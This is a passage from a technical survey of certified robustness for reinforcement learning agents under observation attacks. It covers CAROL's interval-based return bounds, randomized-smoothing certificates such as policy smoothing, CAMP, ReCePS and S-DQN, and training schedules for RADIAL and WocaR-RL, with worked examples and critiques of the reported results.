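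CAROL's training penalty gives an agent no reason to prefer a long route home over a short one, even when the long route ends with a smaller gap. Neither route gives a reward at the fork, so a one-step rollout from there has a gap of zero whichever way the agent goes. In the final states, the gap is 20 on the short route and 2 on the long one, and the penalty there pushes the agent to act more steadily. WocaR-RL's critic does give the agent a reason to prefer the long route, though without a proof. CAROL uses longer rollouts only after training, when Yang and colleagues certify the finished policy.

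### Why the intervals grow

Long rollouts on intervals are hard even in very simple systems. Keep the environment and the attacker from the example, leave out the noise, and let the policy play minus the number it observes. If the attacker shifts the observation by $\delta$, the next state is

$$s'=s-(s+\delta)=-\delta.$$

The policy cancels the old state completely, so the true state stays between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Interval arithmetic does not capture this cancellation, because it adds the interval for $s$ to the interval for $a$ without recording that $a$ depends on $s$. If the state's interval has width $w$, the observation's and the action's intervals each have width $w+1$, and the next state's has width $2w+1$.

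| Steps | True width | Interval width | True lowest total reward | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | −2 | −13 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,023 | −5 | −1,018 |

The widths would be the same for the original policy, $a=s$, and they are correct for that policy because it doubles every error. Intervals therefore give a controller that removes errors the same widths as one that amplifies them. This is a serious weakness, since a controller observes the state mainly to correct errors. The margin $\varepsilon_E$ adds to the growth at every step.

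*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks (2022)* illustrates this dependency problem with a short example. If $x$ lies in $[0,1]$, interval arithmetic puts $x-x$ in $[-1,1]$, even though it is always 0. The paper also describes a second source of error, the wrapping effect, which comes from enclosing a set of another shape in a box. Suppose each step of a system rotates the state by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around a rotated square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square, so after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the true set, which is back at its starting position.

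This kind of growth happens even without an attacker. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations (2023)* uses intervals to enclose only the computer's rounding errors. For one neural controller over a 1,000-step episode, the calculation needed at least 163 bits of precision, about three times as many as ordinary double-precision numbers have.

One remedy is to cut the set of states into smaller boxes, bound each separately and take the union, as *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems (2023)* does. Cutting the interval in the example into ten pieces at every step would keep its width below 1.25. But Hopper has 11 coordinates, and cutting each into ten pieces would produce $10^{11}$ boxes. A practical method therefore has to choose carefully where to cut.

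Another remedy is to bound the policy and environment together as one function. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, point out that feeding the policy's whole output range back into the environment amounts to treating the policy as an adversary. Their method combines linear bounds on the policy with the slopes of the environment's equations, so that first-order effects can cancel as they do in the example. They apply it to systems with up to 200 state variables, but the method needs the equations of motion, which a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't have.

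### What the theorem guarantees

CAROL's model is only an approximation, so its certificates are "probabilistically sound", meaning that they hold with high probability under certain assumptions. Let $R$ be the agent's expected total reward over $T$ steps under the strongest attacker, $R^\#$ the worst-case reward from one rollout on boxes, and $\hat R$ the average of $N$ such results. Yang and colleagues prove a bound that fails with a chance of no more than $\delta$:

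$$R\ \ge\ \hat R\ -\ \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}[R^\#]}{\delta N}}\ -\ C\left(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\right).$$

The middle term accounts for sampling error. The average of $N$ rollouts may be too high by chance, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the size of this error at a given confidence level. Yang and colleagues average over 25 starting states, so the formula subtracts 0.89 standard deviations of $R^\#$ at 95% confidence and two at 99%.

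The last term covers model error. The theorem assumes that the environment and the model both add Gaussian noise of fixed size to a predictable next state, and that at each step the model's prediction is within $\varepsilon_E$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta_E$. If every prediction is that accurate, the boxes contain the true trajectory, so over $T$ steps they contain it with probability at least $(1-\delta_E)^T$. Yang and colleagues choose $\varepsilon_E$ so that $1-\delta_E=0.9$, which makes this bound 90% for one step, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty.

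For the remaining cases, $C$ limits how far the bound can be wrong:

$$C=L_r(1+L_\pi)\,d_E\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1-k^{\,i-1}}{1-k},\qquad k=L_EL_\pi.$$

$d_E$ is the largest error the model makes anywhere. The constants $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_E$ bound how much the reward, the policy and the model can magnify a change in their inputs. At $T=10$, the sum is 16 if $k=0.5$, because each error fades, and 1,013 if $k=2$, because errors double at every step.

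This formula appears to give too small a value, because it includes only errors that pass through the policy. Suppose the policy always outputs zero, so $L_\pi=0$, and the model leaves the state unchanged while the true state drifts by $d_E$ per step. After ten steps the model is wrong by $10d_E$, but the proof allows for only $d_E$. Setting $k=L_E(1+L_\pi)$ would correct this. The proof makes the same allowance for the reward but not for the next state.

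Nobody can compute $C$, because $d_E$ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those the model was never trained on. In practice, this matters more than the correction. Yang and colleagues report $\hat R$ itself as the certified value, without subtracting either term. The boxes used to compute $\hat R$ include the margin $\varepsilon_E$, but the reported values are not lower bounds in the theorem's sense.

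The probability $1-\delta_E$ is also hard to interpret under attack. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the largest error over all states and actions, so they estimate the error on sampled transitions. These come from the data collected during training if the model was trained alongside a policy, and from random policies if it was trained separately. A margin that covers 90% of these transitions is weak evidence of how large the error is in states that an attacker can bring about. The attacker could steer the robot towards the other 10%, or to states that appear in no dataset, where the model might predict that the robot recovers safely when it would really fall.

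In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, an episode ends when the robot falls, and the agent earns no reward after that. The pseudocode adds up rewards for all $T$ steps without checking whether the episode has ended, so an implementation that follows it literally could count rewards the agent never receives.

Wendl and colleagues' reachability analysis has no such model error, because it uses the true equations of motion.

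### Certified results on simulated robots

Yang and colleagues trained CAROL with a budget of 0.075 on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 on Walker2d and Ant. They then certified the policies for a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, which is about 13 to 19 times smaller than the training budgets. They used IBP for training and the tighter CROWN bounds for certification.

CAROL's certified reward per step was higher than plain MBPO's, but it fell as the horizon grew. CAROL no longer gave good certified values at a horizon of 10 steps on Ant and 20 steps on HalfCheetah. A full episode has 1,000 steps, so these certificates cover at most a few percent of an episode.

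SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO do not learn a model of the environment, so to compare them with CAROL, Yang and colleagues trained five additional models on data from random policies and used these to certify all the agents. CAROL's certified values were consistently higher than those of the other methods, and only slightly lower than the values certified with its own model.

They also repeated the comparison with $\varepsilon_E=0$, as if the models were perfect. The certified values rose, and Walker2d could be certified over longer horizons, but CAROL's lead over the other methods stayed about the same. So interval growth is probably a larger obstacle on Ant and HalfCheetah than the margin for model error.

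Yang and colleagues checked some of the bounds by plotting them beside the rewards that CAROL's agents earned under MAD from the same starting state. The bounds were always lower, and the gap widened with the horizon. The researchers take this as a sign that the bounds are sound, but it is weak evidence. The MAD reward is only an upper bound on the worst-case reward, so the check would expose a bound above the MAD reward but miss one that lies between it and the true worst case.

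### Returns under attack

The attacked returns cover whole episodes at the full training budget. The table gives means and standard deviations over 100 episodes.

| Robot (budget) | Agent | No attack | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | MBPO | 3,246 ± 76 | 2,874 ± 203 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,424 ± 164 | 3,214 ± 285 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 3,547 ± 167 | 3,100 ± 368 |
| | CAROL | 3,290 ± 105 | 3,201 ± 101 |
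| Ant (0.05) | MBPO | 4,052 ± 526 | 406 ± 84 |
| | SA-PPO | 5,369 ± 96 | 5,327 ± 113 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 4,694 ± 220 | 4,479 ± 233 |
| | CAROL | 5,697 ± 278 | 5,362 ± 243 |
| HalfCheetah (0.075) | MBPO | 7,706 ± 710 | 2,315 ± 567 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,194 ± 651 | 3,232 ± 660 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 3,687 ± 439 | 3,410 ± 684 |
| | CAROL | 5,822 ± 2,402 | 3,962 ± 900 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | MBPO | 3,816 ± 212 | 3,617 ± 228 |
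| | SA-PPO | 4,272 ± 222 | 4,444 ± 286 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 2,935 ± 272 | 3,023 ± 382 |
| | CAROL | 3,784 ± 329 | 3,774 ± 260 |

CAROL helps most clearly on Ant, where it loses 6% of its return under attack and plain MBPO loses nine tenths, though SA-PPO does about as well as CAROL there. On HalfCheetah, CAROL has the highest return under attack, but its return without an attack is nearly 1,900 points lower than MBPO's, and its results vary widely between episodes. On Walker2d, MBPO is already robust to this attack, CAROL adds little, and SA-PPO is well ahead of both.

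RADIAL-PPO may be at a disadvantage in this comparison. Its natural return on Walker2d is 2,935, while Oikarinen and colleagues report 5,252 for their own agent, trained with a larger budget. MAD is also a weak test, and Yang and colleagues did not test CAROL against a learned attacker.

On Ant, CAROL and SA-PPO perform similarly under the MAD attack, although CAROL's policies are easier to certify. Part of CAROL's lead in certified reward may therefore come from training with IBP, which favours networks with tight bounds, rather than from greater robustness.

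Yang and colleagues tested one variant, CAROL-SS, which computes the ordinary loss on data from the real environment instead of data simulated by the learned model. CAROL learned much faster than CAROL-SS and reached a similar or better natural return. On Ant, CAROL trained for 900,000 steps and CAROL-SS for 5 million. This shows that simulated data speeds up learning, but not whether the worst-case rollouts need to be longer, because no experiment varies their length.

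With one-step rollouts, each CAROL training step takes about twice as long as an MBPO step, because CAROL has to compute both a centre and a width for every box. A ten-step rollout would pass the box through the policy and the model ten times, and the gradient would have to pass back through all ten passes.

### Training on longer rollouts

Later methods train on multi-step bounds, but mostly to guarantee safety rather than reward. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains controllers for cars and drones that provably avoid obstacles for the first $K$ steps. It chains $K$ copies of the policy and a neural model of the environment into one deep network, then bounds the output with an extension of CROWN, which keeps the link between state and action that plain intervals lose. The loss includes a penalty whenever the box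 of reachable states overlaps an unsafe region. If the unsafe region runs from 2 to 3 and the box from 1 to 2.4, the penalty is $(2.4-2)(3-1)=0.8$, and it falls to zero once the box ends below 2.

The bounds get looser as the repeated network gets deeper, so training starts with a one-step horizon and gradually lengthens it. The algorithm also stores starting regions that came close to violating safety at earlier steps and keeps training on them, since a fix for step 30 could otherwise undo the guarantee for step 10. Memory also limits the horizon, because computing the gradient requires every layer of the repeated network. Wu and colleagues therefore cut the horizon into segments and start each one from the box at the end of the previous one. The gradient passes only through the last segment, but each cut loses the link between state and action.

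In this way they verified safety for 80 steps of lane following, for 50 steps in three tasks with a car or a 2D drone, and for 15 steps with a 3D drone that has 12 state variables. The best of five existing safe reinforcement learning methods reached 4 to 14 steps, though none of them trains on verified bounds. Safety greatly reduced the reward in lane following, where the average was 214, compared with 383 for the best alternative. In three of the five tasks, Wu and colleagues also needed two to four controllers for different starting regions.

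These results suggest that CAROL's rollouts could be extended beyond one step. But Wu and colleagues solve an easier problem. They treat the neural model as exact, and their agent observes the true state, so only its starting state is uncertain. An attacker who perturbs the observations would add new uncertainty at every step.

Other methods also put multi-step bounds into the training loss. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) trains policies for a quadrotor and a simple wheeled vehicle that a fast, loose verifier can confirm are safe while they run. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) applies the idea to a neural model of the environment, which it penalises for large reachable sets as well as wrong predictions. It lengthens the horizon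 during training. *Canopy* (2024), which controls how fast a computer sends data over a network, is closest to CAROL in form. Its learner maximises its ordinary reward while a verifier checks a required property.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments (2026)* presents ReCORS, which sets a margin for model error using conformal prediction. This statistical technique uses held-out data to choose a margin with a known chance of covering the next error. Combined with reachability analysis, it gives a stated level of confidence that the system stays safe over a fixed horizon. But the standard guarantee of conformal prediction requires new data to resemble the held-out data, and an attacker who steers the agent into unfamiliar states would break that condition.

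Recent work on certified return has mostly dropped the learned model. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) both add random noise to the agent's observations and derive their bounds from the noise's statistics, so they don't have to predict where an attack would lead the agent.

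## Training for certified return under random smoothing

Random smoothing gives a certified return without a learned model of the environment. The agent adds Gaussian noise to every observation before acting. If it does well under many draws of the noise, an attacker who shifts the observations slightly cannot change its chance of doing well by much. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses this idea to derive a lower bound on the return of a whole episode.

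At step $t$ the attacker adds $\delta_t$ to the observation and the agent adds noise $\zeta_t$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$, so the policy acts on $s_t+\delta_t+\zeta_t$. The attacker may distribute the perturbations over the episode in any way that satisfies

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\ \le\ \tau.$$

The budget $\tau$ covers the whole episode and uses the Euclidean norm, whereas the budget $\epsilon$ in the earlier methods applies separately at each step.

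### The chance of reaching a given return

Suppose that, without an attacker, the noisy agent earns a return of at least $C$ with probability $p$. Then

$$\Pr[\text{return}\ge C\text{ under attack}]\ \ge\ \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$.

The derivation is easiest for an episode with a single step. The noise vectors that lead to success form a set with probability $p$, and the attack shifts the centre of the noise by at most $\tau$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about telling two distributions apart, identifies the set of probability $p$ that loses the most probability under such a shift. For two Gaussians with the same spread, this set is the half-space of vectors whose coordinate in the direction of the shift is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. After a shift of $\tau$, the noise lands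 in this half-space with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\tau/\sigma)$, which is therefore a lower bound on the probability of success under attack.

For example, suppose an agent wins 90% of its rounds of Pong with noise of $\sigma=0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, an attacker with $\tau=0.05$ cannot push the win rate below $\Phi(0.78)$, or 78%. The bound falls to 61% at $\tau=0.1$ and 24% at $\tau=0.2$. In practice $p$ is an estimate. If the 90% comes from 10,000 rounds, a standard correction for sampling error puts the true win rate above 88.6% with 95% confidence, which lowers the bound at $\tau=0.05$ to 76%.

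### Attackers who adapt to the noise

This argument comes from image classification, where the attacker fixes the perturbation before the classifier draws its noise. The noisy image then follows a Gaussian around a shifted point. In a game, the attacker can see how the noise affected one step before choosing the next perturbation. Suppose an attacker does nothing at the first step, then uses the whole budget at the second step only if the first noise value was positive. This shifts only half of the joint distribution of the two disturbances, so the result isn't Gaussian and the half-space argument no longer applies.

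Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound holds anyway. They first show that for every randomised attacker, some deterministic attacker does at least as much damage. They then prove an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that in the worst case over all success sets, an adaptive attacker can do no more damage than one who uses the whole budget on the first coordinate of the first observation. That attack doesn't depend on the noise, so the shifted distribution is Gaussian and the formula is the same as for images.

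They also show that the bound is tight, meaning that some environment and policy attain it exactly. In such an environment, success can depend entirely on one coordinate of the first observation. Most games don't depend so heavily on a single coordinate, so real attackers may do far less damage than the bound allows.

### From a threshold to the expected return

If returns cannot be negative, the expected return is the integral over all thresholds $C$ of the probability of reaching $C$. Kumar and colleagues therefore apply the bound at each threshold and add up the results. Suppose an agent earns 200 with probability 0.5, 100 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so its mean return is 140. At $\tau/\sigma=0.5$, the bound lowers the probability of earning at least 100 from 0.9 to 0.78, and the probability of earning 200 from 0.5 to 0.31. The certified expected return is $100\times0.78+100\times0.31$,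 or about 109.

*CROP* (2021) has a simpler bound, based on how fast the mean return can change. If returns lie between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$, the mean cannot fall by more than $(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\tau/\sigma$. In the example this gives only 60. CROP's percentile bound is tighter. At $\tau/\sigma=0.5$, the median return under attack is at least the 31st percentile of the returns without an attack. CROP also has a certificate that smooths the Q-function at each state and searches through the action changes an attacker could cause, but this search again has exponentially many branches.

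Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, bound the mean directly. An attack replaces the distribution of noisy episodes with another one, and the budget limits the difference between them, which they measure with an f-divergence. They look for the lowest mean return over all distributions whose divergence is at most $d$. Convex duality reduces this search to two numbers:

$$\max_{\nu>0,\ b}\ \left\{b-\nu d-\nu\,\mathbb{E}\left[f^*\left(\frac{b-J}{\nu}\right)\right]\right\}.$$

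Here $J$ is the return of a noisy episode without an attack, and $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of the function that defines the divergence. Any choice of $\nu$ and $b$ gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to choose $\nu$ and $b$, then estimate the expectation from 10,000 new episodes at 99% confidence. The method also covers attacks that change a limited number of actions.

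Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than Kumar and colleagues, most clearly in Freeway, with a gap that narrows as $\sigma$ grows. The gain seems to come from a smaller correction for sampling error or from the choice of thresholds, because the divergence itself cannot produce it. If the return falls steadily as the first noisy reading rises, a single attack lowers the probability of reaching each threshold to its bound for all thresholds at once. The threshold method is then exact, and no valid method that uses only the distribution of returns can certify a higher return. In the example, the divergence that Mu and colleagues use for Euclidean budgets gives at most about 102, compared with 109 from the threshold method, which conflicts with their argument that the new bound is never looser.

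### What the certificate covers

Return bounds from random smoothing hold for any network, including one whose weights are secret, and for environments with unknown or random dynamics. They also hold against attackers who plan ahead, and the average return they bound accounts for random starting conditions. Interval methods need a model of the environment to bound the return.

Computing the certificate requires running thousands of complete episodes, and the result holds only at a stated confidence level. If the episodes come from a simulator, the certificate applies to the simulator. The agent also has to keep adding noise after deployment, because the certificate applies only to the noisy agent.

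The largest restriction is the small attack budget that the certificates cover. A change of 1/255 to every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame has a Euclidean length of $84/255=0.33$. A round of Pong takes about 100 steps, so an attacker who does this at every step needs $\tau=3.3$. With $\sigma=0.1$, that is 33 standard deviations, and the certified win rate is practically zero. The certificates therefore give practically no guarantee against the per-step attacks in the Atari tests of RADIAL-RL and WocaR-RL. They are useful against attackers who change only a few frames or make much smaller changes.

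The certificates can be informative within that limit. Kumar and colleagues certified higher returns for smoothed agents than undefended agents earned under attack, both in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in a version of Pong that ends after one point. They found that the certificates do not scale to a full game of Pong.

### From local radii to a training loss: CAMP

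Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with the same kind of noise they used in testing. This accustoms the agent to noise, but the loss has no term for improving the certificate. *CAMP in the Odyssey* adds such a term to the DQN loss. CAMP stands for "certified-radius-maximising policy". The global certified radius is the largest $\tau$ at which the certified expected return stays above a target.

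Computing that radius takes thousands of games and a numerical search, so it has no usable gradient. CAMP therefore starts from a looser radius that depends only on the noisy agent's mean return $\bar J$ and the target $C$:

$$\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\bar J-J_{\min}}{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{C-J_{\min}}{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}\right)\right].$$

With a mean of 140, a range of 0 to 200 and a target of 100, this is $0.52\sigma$. The radius grows with the mean return, which an attacker can lower only by changing actions. That leads to a local radius for each step,

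$$R_t=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\bar Q(s_t,a_1)-l}{u-l}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\bar Q(s_t,a_2)-l}{u-l}\right)\right],$$

where $\bar Q$ is the Q-value averaged over the noise, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the best action and the runner-up, and $l$ and $u$ are limits on the Q-values. No perturbation shorter than $R_t$ can make the runner-up overtake the best action. If the averaged values are 2 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4 and $\sigma=0.1$, the radius is 0.016. Lowering the runner-up's value to 1 doubles it to 0.034. A total budget below the smallest local radius in the episode is too small to change any of these rankings, so local radii also give a global one.

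During training, CAMP does not compute $R_t$. It widens the gap between the two Q-values instead, using a single draw of noise:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}=\lambda\max\left\{0,\ m-\left[Q(s+\zeta,a_1)-Q(s+\zeta,a_2)\right]\right\}.$$

The margin $m$ is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current batch, so the penalty is nonzero for nearly every observation. The loss does not require interval bounds or the limits $l$ and $u$.

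Adding this penalty to the TD loss makes the network overestimate its Q-values and destabilises training. CAMP avoids this with policy imitation, which uses two networks. A reference network learns Q-values from noisy observations with the ordinary TD loss. The primary network, which plays the game after training, learns from the robustness penalty and an imitation loss. The imitation loss converts both networks' Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and penalises the difference, so the primary network learns which action to choose without having to match the reference network's values. The robustness penalty applies only when the reference network also ranks $a_1$ above $a_2$, to avoid reinforcing a mistake.

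With two actions, widening the gap raises the imitation loss with a slope of less than 0.5. A penalty with $\lambda\ge0.5$ therefore outweighs this increase until the gap reaches $m$. This may explain why values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 16 mostly gave similar certified returns in Cartpole.

Local radii are only loosely linked to the final certificate. The local radius concerns Q-values averaged over the noise, but the agent acts on a single noisy observation. CAMP's smallest Q-gap over 10,000 games of Cartpole was also tiny, at most about 0.0002 in every setting, although a Q-value can reach about 87 in this game. A continuous network that prefers different actions in different states must have a gap of zero somewhere between those states, so training cannot eliminate small gaps entirely. The certificate is still valid because it comes from playing 10,000 noisy games after training and applying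 the bound of Kumar and colleagues.

### Certified returns with CAMP

The main baseline is DQN trained with Gaussian noise of the same size. NoisyNet, a second baseline that randomises the network's weights during training, did worse than the Gaussian one. Highway is a driving simulation. The noise levels and budgets for the Atari games are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Environment | Noise $\sigma$ | Certified expected return compared with Gaussian training |
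|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, one frame | 0.2–1.0 | Higher throughout, most of all for budgets of 0.2–0.8 |
| Cartpole, five frames | 0.2–1.0 | Twice as high at $\sigma=0.4$ for budgets of 0.2–1.0 |
| Highway | 0.4–2.0 | Much higher at every noise level |
| Pong, one round | 0.05, 0.1 | Slightly higher, mainly for budgets of 0.04–0.25 |
| Freeway | 0.05, 0.1 | Slightly higher, mainly for budgets of 0.15–0.4 |
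| Bank Heist | 0.05, 0.1 | Slightly higher, mainly for budgets of 0–0.3 |

The claim that CAMP achieves "up to twice" the certified return comes from one noise level in one version of Cartpole. On the Atari games, the reference network had the same training as the baseline, and the primary network then trained for another million steps, so part of the small gain there could come from longer training. CAMP also works only for discrete actions.

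Another way to raise the certificate is to make returns more consistent. An agent that always earned 140 would keep a certified return of 140, apart from the correction for sampling, while the agent with three possible outcomes and the same mean gets 109. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 work on risk-sensitive certificates, train agents to maximise

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta J}\right]\approx\mathbb{E}[J]+\frac\beta2\mathrm{Var}[J],\qquad\beta<0,$$

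which penalises variance. In standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, moderate risk aversion in training generally raised the certified bounds, particularly for large budgets. This held even when they certified the ordinary expected return. With too much risk aversion, the policies became overly cautious and the bounds fell again.

### Denoising and voting: S-DQN and S-PPO

Agents trained without noise usually perform poorly when it is added. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, added noise to existing robust agents at test time and found that RADIAL-DQN lost two thirds of its natural return. Their method, S-DQN, puts a denoising network in front of a trained Q-network and trains only the denoiser. The loss combines the squared difference between the denoised and clean observations with a TD error whose target uses clean observations.

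At test time, S-DQN draws many noisy copies of each observation, denoises each one and lets every copy vote for its best action. The action with the most votes wins. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the vote shares of the top two actions, the agent's action cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

$$R_t=\frac\sigma2\left[\Phi^{-1}(v_1)-\Phi^{-1}(v_2)\right].$$

Vote shares always lie between 0 and 1, but CROP averages Q-values, whose range it has to estimate from sampled games. If the true range is wider than the estimate, CROP's radius can be too large. In an example from Sun and colleagues, averaged Q-values of 3 and −3 give a radius of 0.086 if the range is −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if it is −10 to 10.

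The table shows average scores in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, scaled so that ordinary DQN scores 1 without an attack. The budgets limit how much an attack can change each pixel at every step, and 0.01 is about 2.5/255.

| Agent | No attack | PGD 0.01 | PGD 0.03 | PGD 0.05 | PA-AD 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.337 | 0.210 | 0.248 |
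| RADIAL-DQN, noise at test time only | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.264 | 0.240 | 0.265 |
| S-DQN on ordinary DQN | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.601 | 0.377 | 0.442 |
| S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.735 | 0.669 |

S-DQN built on ordinary DQN beats RADIAL-DQN only at the larger attack budgets, while the combination of the two methods does well at every budget. The scores are averages over only five episodes per game. The attacks on the smoothed agents include the agents' own noise, which makes a large difference. In RoadRunner at a budget of 0.05, S-DQN scored 17,740 under ordinary PGD and zero under the version with noise.

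The certificates do not cover these attacks, so S-DQN's good scores under attack are measured rather than proven. Sun and colleagues use 100 votes per step and correct for sampling error, so at $\sigma=0.1$ even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.116. That is about a third of the length of a 1/255 change to every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame.

S-PPO is the version for continuous control. It runs the policy on many noisy copies of an observation and uses the median of the resulting means and spreads, both when collecting data and in PPO's probability ratio. If an attack's length is half the noise's standard deviation, each coordinate of the median action stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the unattacked outputs. On the Walker and Hopper robots, S-PPO with SA-PPO's penalty had a normalised score of 0.604 under the worst of four attacks, compared with 0.266 for SA-PPO. S-PPO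 without any robust training method scored 0.226, so smoothing alone was not enough.

Sun and colleagues also report higher certified returns than for earlier smoothed agents, but they compute these for an agent that draws noise once per step, whereas the agents they deploy combine many draws. With $M$ draws, the same perturbation shifts all $M$ noisy copies, so applying the theorem to the deployed agent would require replacing the budget $\tau$ with $\sqrt M\,\tau$, which is $10\tau$ for 100 draws.

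*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) deploys its trained policies without smoothing, because smoothing them with $\sigma=0.10$ cut their success rate without an attack to about 65%. The certificate does not cover the unsmoothed policies, and the paper uses the certified radius only to check how smooth the training has made them.

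## Setting the training schedule and counting its cost

Training on bounds rarely works if the bounds are at full width from the first step, so RADIAL-RL and WocaR-RL introduce their robust terms gradually. This schedule can affect the result as much as the loss does. It also accounts for much of the computation, which is easy to misjudge because published training times often cover different numbers of steps.

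### Ordinary training first

RADIAL-DQN starts from a finished DQN agent. Oikarinen and colleagues took agents trained on the ordinary loss for 6 million steps and trained them for another 4.5 million with the robust loss added. They found that this order generally made training more effective and helped agents reach high natural returns. This may be because the overlap loss pushes apart the values of actions that the network already ranks differently, so if the ranking is still close to random, the loss makes mistakes harder to correct.

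The share of ordinary training varies a good deal between RADIAL's versions:

| Agent | Ordinary steps | Robust steps | Final budget | Weight κ on the ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN, Atari | 6 million | 4.5 million | 1/255 | 0.8 |
| RADIAL-A3C, Atari | 20 million | 10 million | 1/255 | 0.9 (0.8 in RoadRunner) |
| RADIAL-PPO, ProcGen | 2.5 million | 22.5 million | 1/255 | 0.5 |
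| RADIAL-PPO, MuJoCo | 1 million | 3.1 million | 0.075 or 0.15 | 0.5 |

On ProcGen, Oikarinen and colleagues also tried starting from a fully trained PPO agent. The results were similar, so they trained from scratch, which takes less computation in total.

WocaR-DQN also trains from scratch, in a single run of 6 million steps. Liang and colleagues keep the weight on the worst-case critic at zero for the first 2 million steps, then raise it exponentially to 0.5 over the remaining 4 million. The perturbation budget rises faster than this weight, so the critic can learn the effects of small attacks before the agent starts to rely on its predictions. Those predictions are meaningless at first because the critic starts from random weights.

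### Raising the perturbation budget

In the two-action network, starting the budget at its full value makes the overlap penalty dominate the loss. At a budget of 0.2, no attacker can change the action, but IBP puts $Q(A)$ in $[1.2,2.8]$ and $Q(B)$ in $[1.1,1.9]$. The overlap penalty is then $0.5\times(1.9-1.2+0.25)=0.475$. With a target of 1.9 for A, the ordinary loss is 0.01, so even at $\kappa=0.8$ the penalty contributes about 12 times as much to the total. In a deep network, the intervals widen at every layer and the imbalance can be far worse. An easy way to lower the penalty is to shrink the weights until the output hardly depends on the observation, but the resulting agent is useless even though it is robust.

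If the budget $\epsilon$ starts at zero instead, the penalty in this example stays at zero until $\epsilon$ reaches about 0.042, then grows by only 0.03 for every 0.01 added to the budget. The network can narrow its intervals gradually while the ordinary loss is still large enough to keep the predictions accurate.

RADIAL-DQN raises the budget from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million robust steps, on a smoothed linear schedule, and trains at the full budget for the last half million. RADIAL-A3C reaches the full budget after two thirds of its robust steps. RADIAL-PPO on ProcGen starts at $10^{-10}$ and increases the budget exponentially, then linearly, until it levels off at 1/255, a total increase of about 25 doublings. The slow start may suit PPO, whose probability bounds can widen quickly.

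### Weighting the robust term

The letter κ means nearly opposite things in RADIAL and WocaR-RL. In RADIAL, κ is the weight on the ordinary loss, so $\kappa=1$ switches robust training off. In WocaR-RL, $\kappa_{wst}$ is the weight on the worst case, so $\kappa_{wst}=0$ switches that part off. Both papers use the value 0.8, which leaves the robust loss with a fifth of the total weight in RADIAL-DQN but is the highest weight the worst-case critic reaches on any robot in WocaR-PPO. SA-DQN also has a κ, which multiplies its penalty and takes values between 0.005 and 0.02. These values can't be carried over from one method to another because the losses they multiply have different scales.

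WocaR-PPO also raises its weight from zero, linearly to 0.8 on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and exponentially to 0.5 on Ant.

The overlap loss has another setting, the size of its safety margin. Oikarinen and colleagues set it to half the predicted gap between two actions "for simplicity" and did not tune it, but they later tried other values. With a margin of a quarter of the gap, the natural return in RoadRunner fell from 44,495 to 20,385. In BankHeist the natural return hardly changed, and the score under the largest attack fell only from 1,183 to 1,114. With a margin of three quarters, the agents scored 4,870 in RoadRunner and 896 in BankHeist whatever the attack, and Oikarinen and colleagues think the agents had collapsed to a simple policy. Luck in training may explain part of these differences, but the default is not safe to change without testing.

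### Choosing the bound method

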